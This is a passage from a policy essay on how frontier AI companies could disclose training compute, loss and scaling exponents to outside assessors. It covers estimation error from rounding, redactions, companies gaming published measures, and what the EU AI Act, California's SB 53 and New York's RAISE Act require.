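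Outsiders can still estimate the scaling exponent from rounded compute figures if the models span a wide range of compute. If a company rounds each figure to the nearest half order of magnitude, the compute ratio between two models can be off by a factor of about 3. For two models that appear a hundredfold apart, a true exponent of 0.15 could then look like anything from 0.11 to 0.19, and halving the reducible loss could seem to take from 40 to 470 times the compute. For models that appear 10,000-fold apart, that range narrows to between 60 and 200 times. Rounding the losses is much worse, because the exponent depends on small differences between them.

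An assessor could instead fit the curve in private and publish only α, E and their joint uncertainty. Rivals would learn very little, but readers would have to trust one team's choice of runs and formula. Even a list of redactions can reveal too much. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without disclosing what the company had removed.

How sensitive a number is also depends on whether competitors have published theirs. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic contains the company's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic withheld those figures in November and published its loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published its own. Companies could avoid waiting for each other by publishing on the same day. Sam Altman has pointed to a possible forum, a White House accord under which laboratories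 agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

### Gaming and burden

Any published measure gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of what it measures. A secret test that changes regularly is harder to train for, and reporting separate losses for several kinds of text makes narrow improvements visible. Neither precaution prevents a company from making its base model look weaker, so an assessor also has to inspect how the model produces its probabilities.

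Companies could misreport compute too, for example by labeling part of a training run as something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the GPU-hours it uses, with details such as the type of work, the chip and the model. They think that their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

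Compute figures accurate to within 6% would be good enough for estimating a scaling exponent if that accuracy held for individual training runs. With two runs a factor of ten apart and 6% errors in opposite directions, an exponent of 0.050 would be estimated as 0.048 or 0.053. But if 6% of a company's total compute is missing and all of it belongs to one small run, the figure for that run could be badly wrong.

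Some items are much more burdensome than others. Companies already know their training compute, dates and base models. A series of small runs would add only about 0.11% to the flagship's compute if the largest used a thousandth of that compute and each of the others used a tenth of the one above it. Many companies will have done such runs anyway to plan the flagship. The outside test and the forecast register need staff and an institution to run them. Only a full rerun of a new recipe at last year's scale could use a substantial share of a company's compute.

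### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring any of this. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters, the compute used for training and the training time. They have to give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Companies don't have to publish this documentation, but they do have to publish a summary of the training data.

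The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and companies must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply must also report on the safety of each such model. The AI Office receives this report with only the redactions that national security laws require. If publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, signatories also publish a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information.

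The Code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. Of the existing rules, this comes closest to requiring a recorded forecast, but it covers risk tiers rather than loss, and signatories can give a range of dates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model. Neither document has to include compute or loss. Companies may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't provide for any official to routinely compare the redacted and unredacted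 versions.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reported that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below this threshold in a single training run. A model could still exceed it once all stages are added together. Without the compute figures, the public can't tell which Claude models the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed let companies redact the safety protocol they publish, but gave state officials access to a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

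Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. The proposal most relevant to data access is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Depending on their powers, these evaluators could obtain much of what the table assigns to assessors, and a company couldn't end their access the way it can end an invited assessor's.

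None of the European, Californian or New York rules requires a company to report its loss, its scaling exponent, the runs it left out, the efficiency of its new methods or a forecast of its next model's loss. California's duty to explain redactions applies only to documents that SB 53 requires, so it doesn't cover a loss curve that a company publishes voluntarily. METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions in November only because Anthropic had given it the right to do so.
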